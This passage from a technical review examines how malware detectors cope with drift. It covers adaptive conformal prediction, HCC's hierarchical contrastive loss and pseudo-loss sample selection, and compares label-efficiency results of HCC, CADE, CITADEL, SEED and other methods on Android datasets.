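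An operator has to estimate the ratio, which requires many new inputs but no labels for them. The operator can train a second classifier to tell old apps from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an app a 0.8 probability of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Reweighting fails if new apps have features that no old app had, because there are no similar old apps to reweight. It also fails if malware authors copy the features of benign apps, since this changes the probability of each label given the features.

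No method can find the right cutoffs from unlabelled data alone if the shift is unrestricted. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows this by constructing cases in which the unlabelled data are identical but the correct cutoffs for each class differ. Only labels from the new period can distinguish these cases. Methods that use unlabelled data can still work when the shift has a helpful structure.

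Barber and colleagues take a different approach that does not require an estimate of the shift. The operator fixes a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, usually giving recent examples more. The guarantee becomes

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i · d_i, where w̃_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n + 1)

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole list of scores before and after example i and the new input swap places. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that do not overlap. If the examples are independent, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions that example i and the new input came from.

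Suppose an operator has 100 calibration apps from each of the past 12 months, and the distance from the present grows by 0.02 with each month of age:

| Weights | Average distance | Guaranteed coverage at a 90% target | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.13 | 64% | 1,200 |
| Halved with each month of age | 0.04 | 82% | About 300 |

These are worst cases, and actual coverage may be much higher. The equal-weights row also applies to ordinary conformal prediction, so mild drift can cause only a mild loss of coverage. If the data are exchangeable, the fixed weights do not reduce coverage. But an operator does not know the distances, and at a 90% target this bound guarantees nothing once the average distance reaches 0.45. Barber and colleagues therefore recommend the method where there is reason to expect gradual change, and a new malware family does not fit that description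 well.

### Adjusting the error level after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. They use a working error level α_t and correct it after each outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

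The proof is short. Adding up the updates shows that γ times the sum of (α − err_t) equals the total change in the working level. That change is limited, because below zero the sets contain every label and cannot miss, while above one they are empty and always miss. So after T outcomes the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

With α_1 = 0.1, this is about 181/T, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 outcomes. In a test on daily share-price volatility, coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed error level failed.

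*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this guarantee is weaker than the original because it applies only on average over the stream. A month of needlessly large sets can offset a month of poor coverage, and coverage can still be poor for one class. For a malware detector, a larger set means {malicious, benign}, which leaves the decision to an analyst, so the method maintains coverage under drift partly by giving analysts more work.

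### Late, missing and selected labels

Every share-price outcome is known the next day, but in the malware loop analysts might label only 50 of 5,000 apps a month. That would give 600 outcomes in a year. Even if they were a fair sample, the limit of 181/T would be 30 percentage points at T = 600. A larger step size tightens the limit but makes the working level swing more.

Labelling only the most suspect apps is a more serious problem. Suppose that the sets miss the true label for exactly 10% of all apps, so no correction is needed. Analysts label the 50 most suspect apps, and the sets miss 20 of them. The updates add up to 30 × 0.0005 − 20 × 0.0045 = −0.075, which cuts the working level from 0.1 to 0.025 in one month. If instead all 50 have sets containing both labels, none of them can miss, and the working level rises to 0.125. Analysts don't label the trojans that the classifier confidently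 passes as benign, so those misses aren't counted. In either case the guarantee applies only to the labelled apps.

Online conformal methods also usually assume that every label is correct, as *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, but antivirus verdicts can be wrong.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that when every label arrives τ steps late, the updates split into τ separate sequences. With a delay of five, for example, outcome 1 affects the working level at step 6, which affects the level at step 11, and so on. If all the sequences start at the same level, the limit on the coverage error becomes τ times as large. At 5,000 apps a month with every label a month late, τ is 5,000, and the limit is of little practical use.

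One proposal is to compare the delay τ with the process's memory L, which is how long past errors help predict future ones. In the simplest simulation, a fraction e^(−τ/L) of the correlation remains after the delay. With a memory of 19.5 steps, 77% remains after five steps and 13% after 40. The ratio τ/L predicted performance well in that simulation, but less well when error size varied or the process switched between regimes. All the tests used simulated numerical errors, so they don't show how long a malware stream's memory is.

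Adaptation can also be slow because the method learns from old predictions. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out that these predictions stay fixed even when they no longer fit the current data, and proposes adjusting them retrospectively. This helps the method adapt faster using labels the operator already has, but it does not supply missing labels.

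Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a setting much closer to rejection. For each input, the system either outputs a prediction set or asks for the true label, but never both, so it never learns whether a set it issued was right. Their solution is to ask at random:

1. With a small fixed probability, request the label and work out how every candidate cutoff would have performed on that input.
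2. Divide the loss of each cutoff by the probability of asking, so that the few labelled inputs stand in for all the others.
3. For every other input, choose a cutoff at random, favouring those with the best estimated record, and output the set.

For a stream of T inputs, the method asks for a share T^(−1/3) of the labels. Expected coverage is at least β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3), where β is a setting that the operator chooses and M is the number of candidate cutoffs. With six cutoffs the numbers are:

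| Inputs | Labels requested | Guaranteed shortfall below β, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 17 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 3.7 percentage points |

They tested the method on a classifier that sorts prompts to a language model into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier's accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts and 59% on prompts rewritten to evade it. With labels for about 5% of the prompts, the method's prediction sets were only somewhat larger at a given coverage than those of adaptive conformal inference, which used every label. The method's sets were still large. With β at 0.75 and 64 cutoffs, the sets for rewritten prompts contained three of the 14 categories on average and included the true one 72% of the time.

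Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing which inputs to query cannot improve the worst-case guarantee over querying at random. This conflicts with the usual practice of labeling only the most suspect apps. An operator who wants to know the actual coverage has to label some apps chosen at random. With fifty random labels, the operator could estimate a coverage of 90% to within about eight percentage points.

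The method also makes two assumptions that are doubtful in malware detection. The first is that the classifier stays fixed, but a monthly loop retrains it. The second is that the inputs do not depend on the system's decisions, but malware authors can test new versions against a detector and release the ones it does not flag.

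## How does a hierarchical contrastive loss learn from drift and flag it?

Chen and colleagues changed how the classifier learns, whereas conformal methods score the predictions of a classifier that is already trained. They train their hierarchical contrastive classifier (HCC) with a loss meant to place new malware near known malware. The operator then computes the same loss for each new app, using the app's predicted label, and treats the result as a drift score.

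### Why new malware landed among benign apps

CADE's contrastive loss treats "benign" as one more label, so it requires the same distance between adware and spyware as between adware and a calculator app. The loss doesn't reward the encoder for finding what different kinds of malware have in common. If 90% of apps are benign, an unfamiliar malicious app can easily end up closest to benign ones.

Chen and colleagues trained an encoder of this kind on benign apps and two malware families, airpush and fakeinst. They then added apps from a third family, admogo, and about half landed in or near the benign region, where a classifier would probably label them benign. Yang and colleagues' test on Android families could not have revealed this problem because it included only malicious apps.

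With the hierarchical loss, all the malware formed one cluster, and the admogo apps fell inside it even though the encoder was not trained on any. Both results come from two-dimensional t-SNE plots, which keep close neighbours together but distort larger distances. They also concern a single family, so they illustrate the idea but are limited evidence for it.

### The three-part loss

HCC trains two networks together. On the APIGraph data, an encoder turns an app's 1,159 features into an embedding of 128 numbers, and a small classifier turns the embedding into f(x), the probability that the app is malicious. The classifier therefore uses the same embedding as the distance calculations, unlike in CADE.

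The hierarchical loss compares each app with the others in its training batch. For a pair at distance d, with a fixed margin m, it counts

- d, if both apps belong to the same malware family;
- max(0, d − m), if both are benign, or both are malicious but from different families;
- max(0, 2m − d), if one is benign and the other malicious.

With m = 1, the contributions are:

| Pair | d = 0.5 | d = 1.5 | d = 2.5 |
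|---|---|---|---|
| Same malware family | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both benign, or malware from different families | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Benign and malicious | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Any distance between two apps in the same malware family raises the loss, so training pulls each family into a tight clump. Two malicious apps from different families, or two benign apps, add to the loss only when they are more than m apart, so malware can form a broad cluster of many such clumps. A benign and a malicious app add to the loss only when they are less than 2m apart. Unlike CADE's loss, this one never pushes two malware families apart.

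For each app, the loss averages over each kind of pair separately and then adds the averages. In a batch with 10% malware, a benign app is paired with about nine benign apps for every malicious one, but the two groups still have equal weight. A random batch would often contain only one member of a small family, so Chen and colleagues draw half of each batch at random, then match every app in it with another that has the same label and family.

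Distances alone do not produce a verdict, so the full training loss adds a classification term:

L = L_hc + λ · L_ce

L_hc is the hierarchical loss, and L_ce is the cross-entropy, which equals −log f(x) for a malicious app and −log(1 − f(x)) for a benign one. Chen and colleagues choose λ so that the two terms have about the same average size.

### From a training loss to a drift score

A contrastive loss applies to pairs of labelled apps, but an operator needs a score for a single app whose label nobody knows yet. Chen and colleagues' solution starts with the cross-entropy term. For a new app, they substitute the predicted label for the true one. The predicted label is the class with the larger probability, so the cross-entropy becomes

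−log(max(f(x), 1 − f(x))) = −log(1 − U(x))

where U(x) is softmax uncertainty. The right-hand side rises whenever U rises:

| f(x) | Predicted label | Softmax uncertainty | Cross-entropy with predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Malicious | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | Benign | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.55 | Malicious | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The two scores therefore rank apps in the same order. This shows that softmax uncertainty is equivalent to a training loss computed with the predicted label, though it gives the operator no new information. Substituting the predicted label for the true one also works for other losses, including ones that don't involve probabilities. Chen and colleagues call the result a pseudo loss.

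For the contrastive part, they also have to decide which training apps to pair with the new one. They use its nearest neighbours, so that the score reflects the part of the embedding where the app has landed:

1. Predict the new app's label.
2. Compute its embedding and those of all the training apps.
3. Find the nearest training apps, as many as are needed to make up one training batch together with the new app.
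4. Take the neighbours that have the predicted label, and average max(0, d − m) over them.
5. Take the neighbours that have the other label, and average max(0, 2m − d) over them.
6. Add the two averages, then add λ times the cross-entropy with the predicted label.

The neighbours keep their true labels throughout. The same-family term disappears because HCC predicts only "malicious" or "benign", so it has no predicted family to compare with a neighbour's. All malicious neighbours fall under step 4 or step 5, whatever their family. A new family that falls inside the malware cluster can therefore get a low score and never reach an analyst. This matters little for detection, because the classifier still flags the apps as malicious, but an operator who wants to name new families would miss this one.

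### High scores, and a blind spot

Some invented cases show how the contrastive part behaves. They use m = 1, leave out the cross-entropy term and count an empty average as zero.

| New app | Predicted label | Distances to neighbours with that label | Distances to neighbours with the other label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two clusters | Malicious | 0.8, 1.4 | 1.1, 1.5 | 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 |
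| Far from everything known | Benign | all 1.8 | none | 0.8 |
| Variant of a known family | Malicious | all 0.2 | none | 0 |
| New malware among benign apps | Benign | all 0.3 | none | 0 |

In the top row, the malicious neighbours contribute 0 and 0.4, averaging 0.2, and the benign ones contribute 0.9 and 0.5, averaging 0.7. Chen and colleagues show a real app of this kind, from a new family called umpay. It lay between the benign and malicious clusters, had neighbours of both kinds, and scored high enough for the method to select it for labelling.

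The app in the second row has a high score because its neighbours are more than m away, even though all their labels match the prediction. Softmax uncertainty can miss such an app because of the closed-world problem.

The third row corresponds to another of Chen and colleagues' examples, two fakeinst apps that had drifted from earlier members of the family. Their embeddings were still very close to known malware, so their scores were among the lowest. The classifier should get such apps right without new labels, so the method can handle gradual drift and save the labeling budget for other apps.

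The last app also scores 0, but its prediction is wrong. With its true label, "malicious", the same neighbours would contribute 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. The pseudo loss uses the predicted label, so with any dataset, a malicious app that is predicted benign and surrounded by benign neighbours fits its label perfectly. The cross-entropy term could still raise the score if the classifier were unsure, but the classifier uses the same embedding, so it will usually be confident in the middle of the benign region.

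One known malicious app nearby would be enough to change the result, because step 5 averages only over neighbours with the other label. A single malicious app at distance 0.3 among a thousand benign ones adds 1.7, as much as a hundred malicious apps at that distance would. This helps when malware is rare, but one benign training app mislabelled as malicious can also raise the scores of all the benign apps around it and waste analysts' time.

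The loss and the score therefore depend on each other. If an ordinary contrastive encoder places half of the admogo apps among benign ones, the pseudo loss will give many of those apps low scores. The pseudo loss can only flag new malware that the encoder keeps out of the benign region, and the hierarchical loss is meant to keep it out. In Chen and colleagues' tests on APIGraph, each component alone improved on the baseline, and the two worked best together.

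### Mecor, June 2014

The clearest example from the seven years of APIGraph data is a ransomware family called Mecor. In June 2014, HCC and the best baseline, a linear classifier with uncertainty sampling, both missed more than 28% of that month's malware. Both classifiers missed every Mecor app, and these accounted for 47% of the missed apps. F1 dropped to 0.83 for HCC and 0.79 for the linear classifier.

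The pseudo loss ranked some of the Mecor apps high enough to be labelled that month. After retraining, HCC's F1 returned to 0.94 in July, and the method selected more Mecor apps in July and October. Uncertainty sampling selected no Mecor apps, and the linear classifier's F1 stayed low for the rest of the year.

HCC did not classify Mecor as malware when it first appeared, so the hierarchical loss had not placed the family inside the malware cluster. HCC's advantage came from how it selected samples using the pseudo loss. For an app classified as benign, the pseudo loss is high only if known malware lies within 2m, if the benign neighbours are more than m away, or if the prediction is uncertain. At least a few Mecor apps must have met one of these conditions. If the whole family had landed deep among benign apps, HCC would probably have missed it in July as well.

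The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pseudo loss, because the two systems also use different classifiers and retrain them differently. It also covers only one family, picked because it caused the most errors in a bad month. Still, it shows how an operator can recover from a complete miss with a few well-chosen labels.

### What the method assumes about malware

HCC works only if new malware resembles known malware more than it resembles benign apps. The loss pulls together the families in the training data, but it can't do this for families that don't exist yet. If known families share very few features, as adware and ransomware may, an encoder can reduce the loss by memorising each family's patterns without learning anything that applies to a new family. This may have happened with Mecor. A trojan whose features mostly match those of benign apps also breaks the assumption, and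 it is the most likely to fall into the blind spot.

The method also needs family names, so in deployment an analyst would have to supply both a verdict and a family for every selected app. Labeling 50 apps for HCC is therefore more work than giving 50 plain verdicts. In the simulation, the analyst can label a June 2014 app as Mecor only because the labels come from later antivirus reports. A real analyst who sees a family in its first month may not have a name for it yet.

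Chen and colleagues put malicious apps without a family name into a family called "unknown". As written, the loss treats any two of these apps as members of the same family, so training pulls them as close together as possible even if they have nothing in common. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of error with the "high" label in Ember-2018, though here it affects only part of the malware.

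Splitting one family under two names does less harm. The loss treats the two halves as different families and only requires them to lie within m of each other, whereas CADE's loss would push them apart. HCC also doesn't need a reliable centroid for each family. Its first year of APIGraph training data contained 104 families, compared with 15 in CADE's largest test on Windows malware. A wrong verdict is more serious than a wrong family name, because it makes the loss push an app away from the apps it belongs with.

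Samples of one family can differ widely even when they are labelled correctly. *FARM* finds dense groups in its embedding, and one family can form several, each with its own centre and distance threshold. HCC's same-family term penalises any distance between these groups, so it pulls an old version of a family and a thoroughly rewritten one together. This might make the encoder ignore features that would help it recognise the next version.

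Finally, contrastive training needs many labelled apps, because both members of a pair must have labels. If only 20% of apps are labelled, only about 4% of all pairs are usable. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) tested HCC with labels for 20% of the initial training data. It measured detection of later malware by the area under the precision-recall curve, a threshold-independent score from 0 to 1, averaged over time. Compared with full labels, the score fell from 0.879 to 0.780 on AndroZoo and from 0.795 to 0.613 on BODMAS, the collection of Windows programs.

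They attribute the larger drop to a lack of "semantic structure", meaning that related programs do not naturally lie close together in the BODMAS data. This is plausible, since many BODMAS features come from hashing, which can merge unrelated strings into one number. However, BODMAS is also 43% malware and covers only about a year, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

### Replacing the family hierarchy

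Several later systems keep the monthly loop but drop the part of the loss that needs family names. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) uses a contrastive loss with two classes, malicious and benign, and also trains on unlabelled apps. It first makes a copy of an unlabelled app in which each feature is flipped with a probability of 1%. If the classifier is at least 95% confident about that copy, its prediction becomes the label for a second copy, made with a flip probability of 5%. This is meant to keep the classifier from depending on any one feature, since the next version of the malware may lack it.

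Most of CITADEL's improvement came from components other than its contrastive loss. On APIGraph with 400 labels a month, F1 was 0.930 without that loss and 0.935 with it. On LAMDA, a dataset of about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, the corresponding scores were 0.770 and 0.777. These differences don't measure what the family hierarchy contributes to HCC, but they suggest that a good selection rule and unlabelled data can provide much of the same benefit.

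Haque and colleagues also ran HCC on LAMDA, where its F1 was only 0.43 with 400 labels a month. It missed 2.5% of the malware but flagged 90% of the benign apps as malware. A linear classifier and boosted decision trees, both with uncertainty sampling, flagged about 92% of the benign apps, so the hierarchical loss was probably not the cause. About half of the apps in LAMDA's training year are malware, compared with under 2% of its 2024 apps. This label shift is much larger than in APIGraph or AndroZoo. Chen and colleagues also designed their loss for data with a benign majority, unlike LAMDA's training year.

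The reported difference in training time may depend partly on batch size. Haque and colleagues used batches of ten apps to time one pass of initial training and one of retraining on 100,000 apps, and measured 2,312 seconds for HCC and 96 for CITADEL. Chen and colleagues used batches of 1,024, and report that a complete training run or monthly update on APIGraph takes ten minutes on one graphics processor.

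Amalapuram and colleagues do not use contrastive loss. Their system, SEED, matches each unlabelled app with a labelled one whose embedding points in a similar direction, then trains the classifier to give both the same output. It doesn't have to push apps apart or use family names. SEED with 20% of the labels scored 0.810 on BODMAS, slightly above HCC with all the labels, and 0.855 on AndroZoo, slightly below it. On APIGraph, the two methods scored about the same when both had 20% of the labels. The family hierarchy may therefore be worth using only where labels are plentiful and families form natural groups.

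*HYDRA* (2026) also uses a hierarchy, but one based on program structure. It compares apps at two levels, using a graph of the possible paths through the code and a higher-level graph of which functions call which. Its contrastive training is designed to learn features that remain useful from one period to the next, so that the detector resists drift before analysts have labelled any new apps. The method doesn't depend on family names, but it has to extract both graphs from every app.

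### Changing which apps analysts see

In their comparison of drift scores, He and colleagues also tested how well each half of the pseudo loss identified the classifier's errors. The AUROC was 0.668 for the cross-entropy half, 0.623 for the contrastive half and 0.667 for the two together, so adding the contrastive half didn't help identify errors. This doesn't contradict the Mecor result, which concerned the choice of apps to label.

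They then replaced the contrastive half with the cross-entropy of the neighbours' own predictions, reasoning that a familiar app should be surrounded by apps about which the classifier is also certain. This raised the AUROC to 0.709 in an initial test. The blind spot remains, because when new malware sits among benign apps, the classifier confidently and correctly labels those neighbours benign. Both versions also require the operator to keep the training data available at prediction time, which He and colleagues note creates storage and security problems if the detector runs on customers' own machines.

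CITADEL scores each new app by adding three terms, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is higher when the gap between the two class probabilities is small, the nearest labelled app is far away, and the maximum probability is low. With only two classes, the gap is 2p − 1, where p is the larger probability, so the first and last terms are identical after rescaling, and the score is twice the uncertainty plus the distance. Since the distance ignores the label of the nearest app, a trojan that is close to a benign app and gets a confident prediction still has a low score.

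SEED instead spends half its labelling budget on the apps closest to known benign examples and half on those closest to known malware. Amalapuram and colleagues first tried labelling the apps furthest from known examples, but most of these were benign, because benign apps drift too and far outnumber malware. Retraining on them biased the classifier towards "benign". The new rule could select new malware that sits deep among benign apps, which the pseudo loss misses, but nearly everything in that region is benign, so 25 labels a month would rarely find it.

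*Uncertainty-Driven Hierarchical Sampling for Unbalanced Continual Malware Detection with Time-Series Update-Based Retrieval* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern, arguing that scores such as the pseudo loss favour the benign majority. Its method chooses apps with a separate network instead. Half of the budget goes to apps whose family is most uncertain, and half to those whose malicious-or-benign verdict is most uncertain. The detector also compares each new app with a small store of examples, up to three from each malware family and 50 benign ones. If the three closest matches are all malicious or all benign, their label overrides the classifier's.

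With 50 labels a month on APIGraph, this system detected 93.0% of malware, compared with 84.9% for HCC, but it correctly passed 95.6% of benign apps, compared with HCC's 99.5%. In a month with 500 malicious and 4,500 benign apps, it would catch about 40 more malicious apps than HCC and raise about 175 more false alarms. Its F1 would be about 0.80, against about 0.90 for HCC. Xie and colleagues prefer F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, and on F2 the two systems were almost equal (0.868 and 0.867). Lowering the probability at which HCC flags apps might produce a similar trade-off.

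Their results do support using family names to select samples. With ten labels a month, removing the family-level part of the sampler cut the detection rate from 89.5% to 73.4%, and in some months the detector found no malware.

Malware authors can exploit the rule that selects apps for labelling, as well as the classifier itself. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who submits apps crafted to have a high pseudo loss, so that analysts label them and the operator trains on them. Even if every label is correct, these apps can shift the decision boundary enough to let other malware through. The attacker could also use up the month's labelling budget on decoys. Every method that chooses apps to label has this weakness, and Chen and colleagues leave the defence as an open problem.

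## Which method gives the best classifier for the same number of labels?

Chen and colleagues ran the main drift scores through the same monthly loop to see which selects the most useful apps to label. Each method started with a fully labelled first year, 2012 for APIGraph and 2019 for AndroZoo. The researchers used the next six months to choose training settings, with a budget of 50 labels a month. They tested on the remaining months, 66 for APIGraph and 18 for AndroZoo, with budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels a month.

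### Results at fixed budgets

The table shows F1 averaged over the test months. The linear SVM (support vector machine) is the type of classifier Drebin uses. For CADE, the table uses the version Yang and colleagues published, which chooses the apps that a linear SVM learns from.

| Dataset | Classifier and drift score | 50 labels | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph | HCC, pseudo loss | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.927 | 0.935 |
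| | Linear SVM, uncertainty | 0.877 | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.890 |
| | Neural network, uncertainty | 0.838 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| | Linear SVM, CADE | 0.717 | 0.822 | 0.845 | 0.855 |
| AndroZoo | HCC, pseudo loss | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.858 |
| | Linear SVM, uncertainty | 0.634 | 0.683 | 0.702 | 0.741 |
| | Neural network, uncertainty | 0.595 | 0.653 | 0.685 | 0.737 |
| | Linear SVM, CADE | 0.503 | 0.525 | 0.591 | 0.595 |

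With 200 labels on APIGraph, HCC missed 9.4% of malware and flagged 0.48% of benign apps, while the linear SVM with uncertainty sampling missed 14.1% and flagged 0.86%. In a month with 500 malicious and 4,500 benign apps, HCC would miss 47 malicious apps instead of 70 and raise 22 false alarms instead of 39. At the AndroZoo error rates, HCC would miss 138 malicious apps instead of 202, with almost the same number of false alarms. CADE did worst of the four methods at every label budget. With 50 labels on APIGraph, it flagged 12.9% of benign apps, which would be about 580 false alarms in the same month.

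On APIGraph, HCC with 50 labels a month matches the best baseline with 400, which Chen and colleagues describe as an eightfold reduction in labels. That ratio makes HCC's advantage sound larger than it is. With 50 labels, the linear SVM's F1 was only 0.015 below HCC's, and it rose so slowly with more labels that even 400 did not quite close the gap. HCC's advantage is larger on AndroZoo, where it beat every baseline with 400 labels while using only 50. The best of those baselines, boosted decision trees, had an F1 of 0.768.

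The choice of settings also affected the results. A linear SVM has a setting, C, that controls how closely it fits its training data. In random splits of the 2012 apps, C = 1 gave an F1 of 0.963 and C = 0.1 gave 0.958. In the monthly loop over the next six months, C = 1 gave 0.879 and C = 0.1 gave 0.900. Choosing C on random splits, as is usual, would therefore have lowered the monthly F1 by 0.021, about half of HCC's lead over the SVM at 200 labels. Chen and colleagues avoided this mistake by tuning every baseline except the published CADE on the monthly loop. But they chose from up to 768 combinations of settings for HCC and seven values of C for the SVM, which may have favoured HCC slightly.

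The monthly budgets also leave out most of the labels used. The first year of APIGraph contains 30,533 labelled apps, and measuring F1 during the six tuning months requires true labels for all of those months' apps, roughly 24,000 more. A budget of 200 labels a month for 66 months comes to 13,200. An operator with fewer labels at the start would probably not get the results in the table.

### Improving the rivals

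The published version of CADE had some disadvantages that had little to do with its drift score. Its encoder chose which apps to label, but the classifier was a separate model trained on the original features. Chen and colleagues also kept the original network design and batch size. They then built an improved version with a larger encoder, matching HCC's, and a neural classifier trained on the embedding. They tuned it on the monthly loop and tried both cold start, which trains from scratch each month, and warm start, which continues from the previous month's weights.

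They also adapted Transcendent to choose apps for labelling. They replaced the majority vote among the ten folds of its cross-conformal evaluator with the median of the ten credibility values, then labelled the apps with the lowest medians.

| Method | APIGraph, 50 labels | APIGraph, 200 | AndroZoo, 50 | AndroZoo, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADE as published | 0.717 | 0.845 | 0.503 | 0.591 |
| Improved CADE, cold start | 0.864 | 0.893 | 0.672 | 0.677 |
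| Improved CADE, warm start | 0.863 | 0.900 | 0.675 | 0.712 |
| Credibility, linear SVM on app features | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.623 | 0.699 |
| Credibility, linear SVM on HCC embedding | 0.860 | 0.902 | 0.686 | 0.803 |
| HCC, pseudo loss | 0.892 | 0.927 | 0.799 | 0.805 |

With 200 labels, the improvements narrow the gap between CADE and HCC from 0.082 to 0.027 on APIGraph and from 0.214 to 0.094 on AndroZoo. More than half of the gap therefore came from the classifier, the encoder and the training procedure, though a better encoder also changes the distances that CADE uses as its score. Improved CADE with 200 labels matches HCC with 50 on APIGraph, which reduces the saving in labels from eightfold to fourfold.

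Some of these results are erratic. When the labeling budget on AndroZoo went from 200 to 400, warm-start CADE's F1 fell from 0.712 to 0.680, while cold-start CADE's rose from 0.677 to 0.779. Extra labels should not make a classifier worse, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods on this dataset may be due to chance.

Credibility computed on the linear SVM did about as well as the SVM's own uncertainty, with 0.882 against 0.885 on APIGraph and 0.699 against 0.702 on AndroZoo, as expected if credibility mostly preserves the order of the score it is computed from. Multiplying credibility by conformal confidence made little difference (0.877 on APIGraph and 0.711 on AndroZoo).

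Applying the same score to HCC's embedding helped much more. On AndroZoo with 200 labels, it brought F1 to 0.803, almost level with full HCC. But full HCC led by 0.114 with 50 labels and by about 0.05 with 100 and 400. The gap was small at 200 labels partly because full HCC's F1 was hardly higher than with 50.

### How much comes from the classifier and how much from the score?

Chen and colleagues also swapped the parts of their method one at a time, on APIGraph with 200 labels:

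| Classifier | Drift score | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Uncertainty | 14.1% | 0.86% | 0.885 |
| HCC | Credibility | 12.3% | 0.53% | 0.910 |
| HCC | Uncertainty | 11.9% | 0.45% | 0.915 |
| Contrastive, without the hierarchy | Pseudo loss | 11.0% | 0.53% | 0.916 |
| HCC | Pseudo loss | 9.4% | 0.48% | 0.927 |

The full method's F1 is 0.0425 higher than the linear SVM's. Replacing the classifier while keeping uncertainty sampling provides 0.0300 of that gain, or 71%, and replacing uncertainty with the pseudo loss provides the other 29%. For the reduction in missed malware, the new classifier accounts for 47% and the pseudo loss for 53%. The choice of sampling score therefore matters more to an operator who worries mainly about missed malware than to one who worries mainly about F1.

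Much of the classifier's share of the improvement may not come from the family hierarchy. Removing the hierarchy but keeping the pseudo loss lowered the score by only 0.012. If the effects add up, the hierarchy and the pseudo loss contribute about 0.012 each, and the remaining 0.018 comes from replacing the linear SVM with a contrastive neural network. An ordinary neural network with warm start and uncertainty sampling scored 0.885, the same as the SVM, so warm start alone does not explain the remaining 0.018.

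These differences are small and come from one dataset and one budget. When Haque and colleagues later ran HCC five times on APIGraph at the same budget, its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.004. The gain from the pseudo loss is about three times that. The difference between uncertainty and credibility on HCC is 0.005, about as large as the variation between runs, so it doesn't justify choosing one over the other.

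Haque and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own system, CITADEL, keeping the model fixed and changing only how it selected 400 apps a month:

| Selection rule | APIGraph | LAMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.799 | 0.361 |
| Smallest gap between class probabilities | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Greatest distance from a labelled app | 0.921 | 0.753 |
| Both combined | 0.930 | 0.770 |

Selecting apps by uncertainty worked about as well as selecting them by distance, and both were far better than choosing at random. Results were similar on the third dataset in that test, with F1 scores of 0.427 for uncertainty, 0.431 for distance and 0.278 for random choice. The two rules might still select quite different apps, since combining them gave a slightly better result than either alone.

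### Why did earlier tests rank the methods differently?

According to Chen and colleagues, the creators of the BODMAS collection of Windows programs compared three selection rules: random choice, uncertainty and nonconformity. They found that uncertainty sampling did very well and nonconformity performed about the same. This agrees with the Android results above for both the linear SVM and HCC.

It is harder to reconcile with the tests that introduced CADE, where CADE did much better than Transcend at finding families left out of training and at choosing apps from Marvin for retraining. Both those tests and the BODMAS comparison sorted by credibility and used conformal confidence only to break ties, so the sorting rule is unlikely to explain Transcend's weaker results.

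One difference between the two evaluations is the task. In the left-out-family tests, a method succeeded if it found members of the new family, whether or not labeling them would improve a malware detector, and CADE's score suits that task. In the monthly loop, labeling an app from a new family helps little if the classifier already flags it correctly, and uncertainty sampling will usually skip such an app.

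Class balance probably matters too. The Android left-out-family test contained only malware, and about half of Marvin is malicious, whereas 90% of the apps in Chen and colleagues' data are benign. When most apps are benign, selecting by distance can use up the labels on unusual but harmless apps, and CADE's encoder may place new malware among the benign apps, as it did with the admogo family.

The nonconformity measure may explain some of Transcend's poor results. Yang and colleagues derived it from softmax probability, whereas Chen and colleagues derived theirs from SVMs. The lack of tuning worked against CADE instead, since the original CADE retraining experiment did not tune its settings and Chen and colleagues copied that setup for their published-CADE baseline. The Marvin test also used only one round of labelling. A method that picks a good first batch from a dataset that has changed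 as a whole may be less suited to 66 rounds of smaller changes.

### Reruns on longer and newer datasets

Haque and colleagues reran the older methods at all four budgets on four Android datasets. They left apps from the six tuning months out of later training, so that every classifier had been trained on only the first year of data when testing began. The table shows F1 with 400 labels a month. The MaMaDroid column is for a new dataset that uses MaMaDroid's features.

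| Method | APIGraph | AndroZoo | LAMDA | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, uncertainty | 0.889 | 0.707 | 0.384 | 0.227 |
| Transcendent, credibility | 0.789 | 0.439 | 0.406 | 0.240 |
| CADE | 0.891 | 0.601 | 0.454 | 0.280 |
| HCC, pseudo loss | 0.924 | 0.755 | 0.430 | 0.300 |
| CITADEL | 0.935 | 0.827 | 0.777 | 0.449 |

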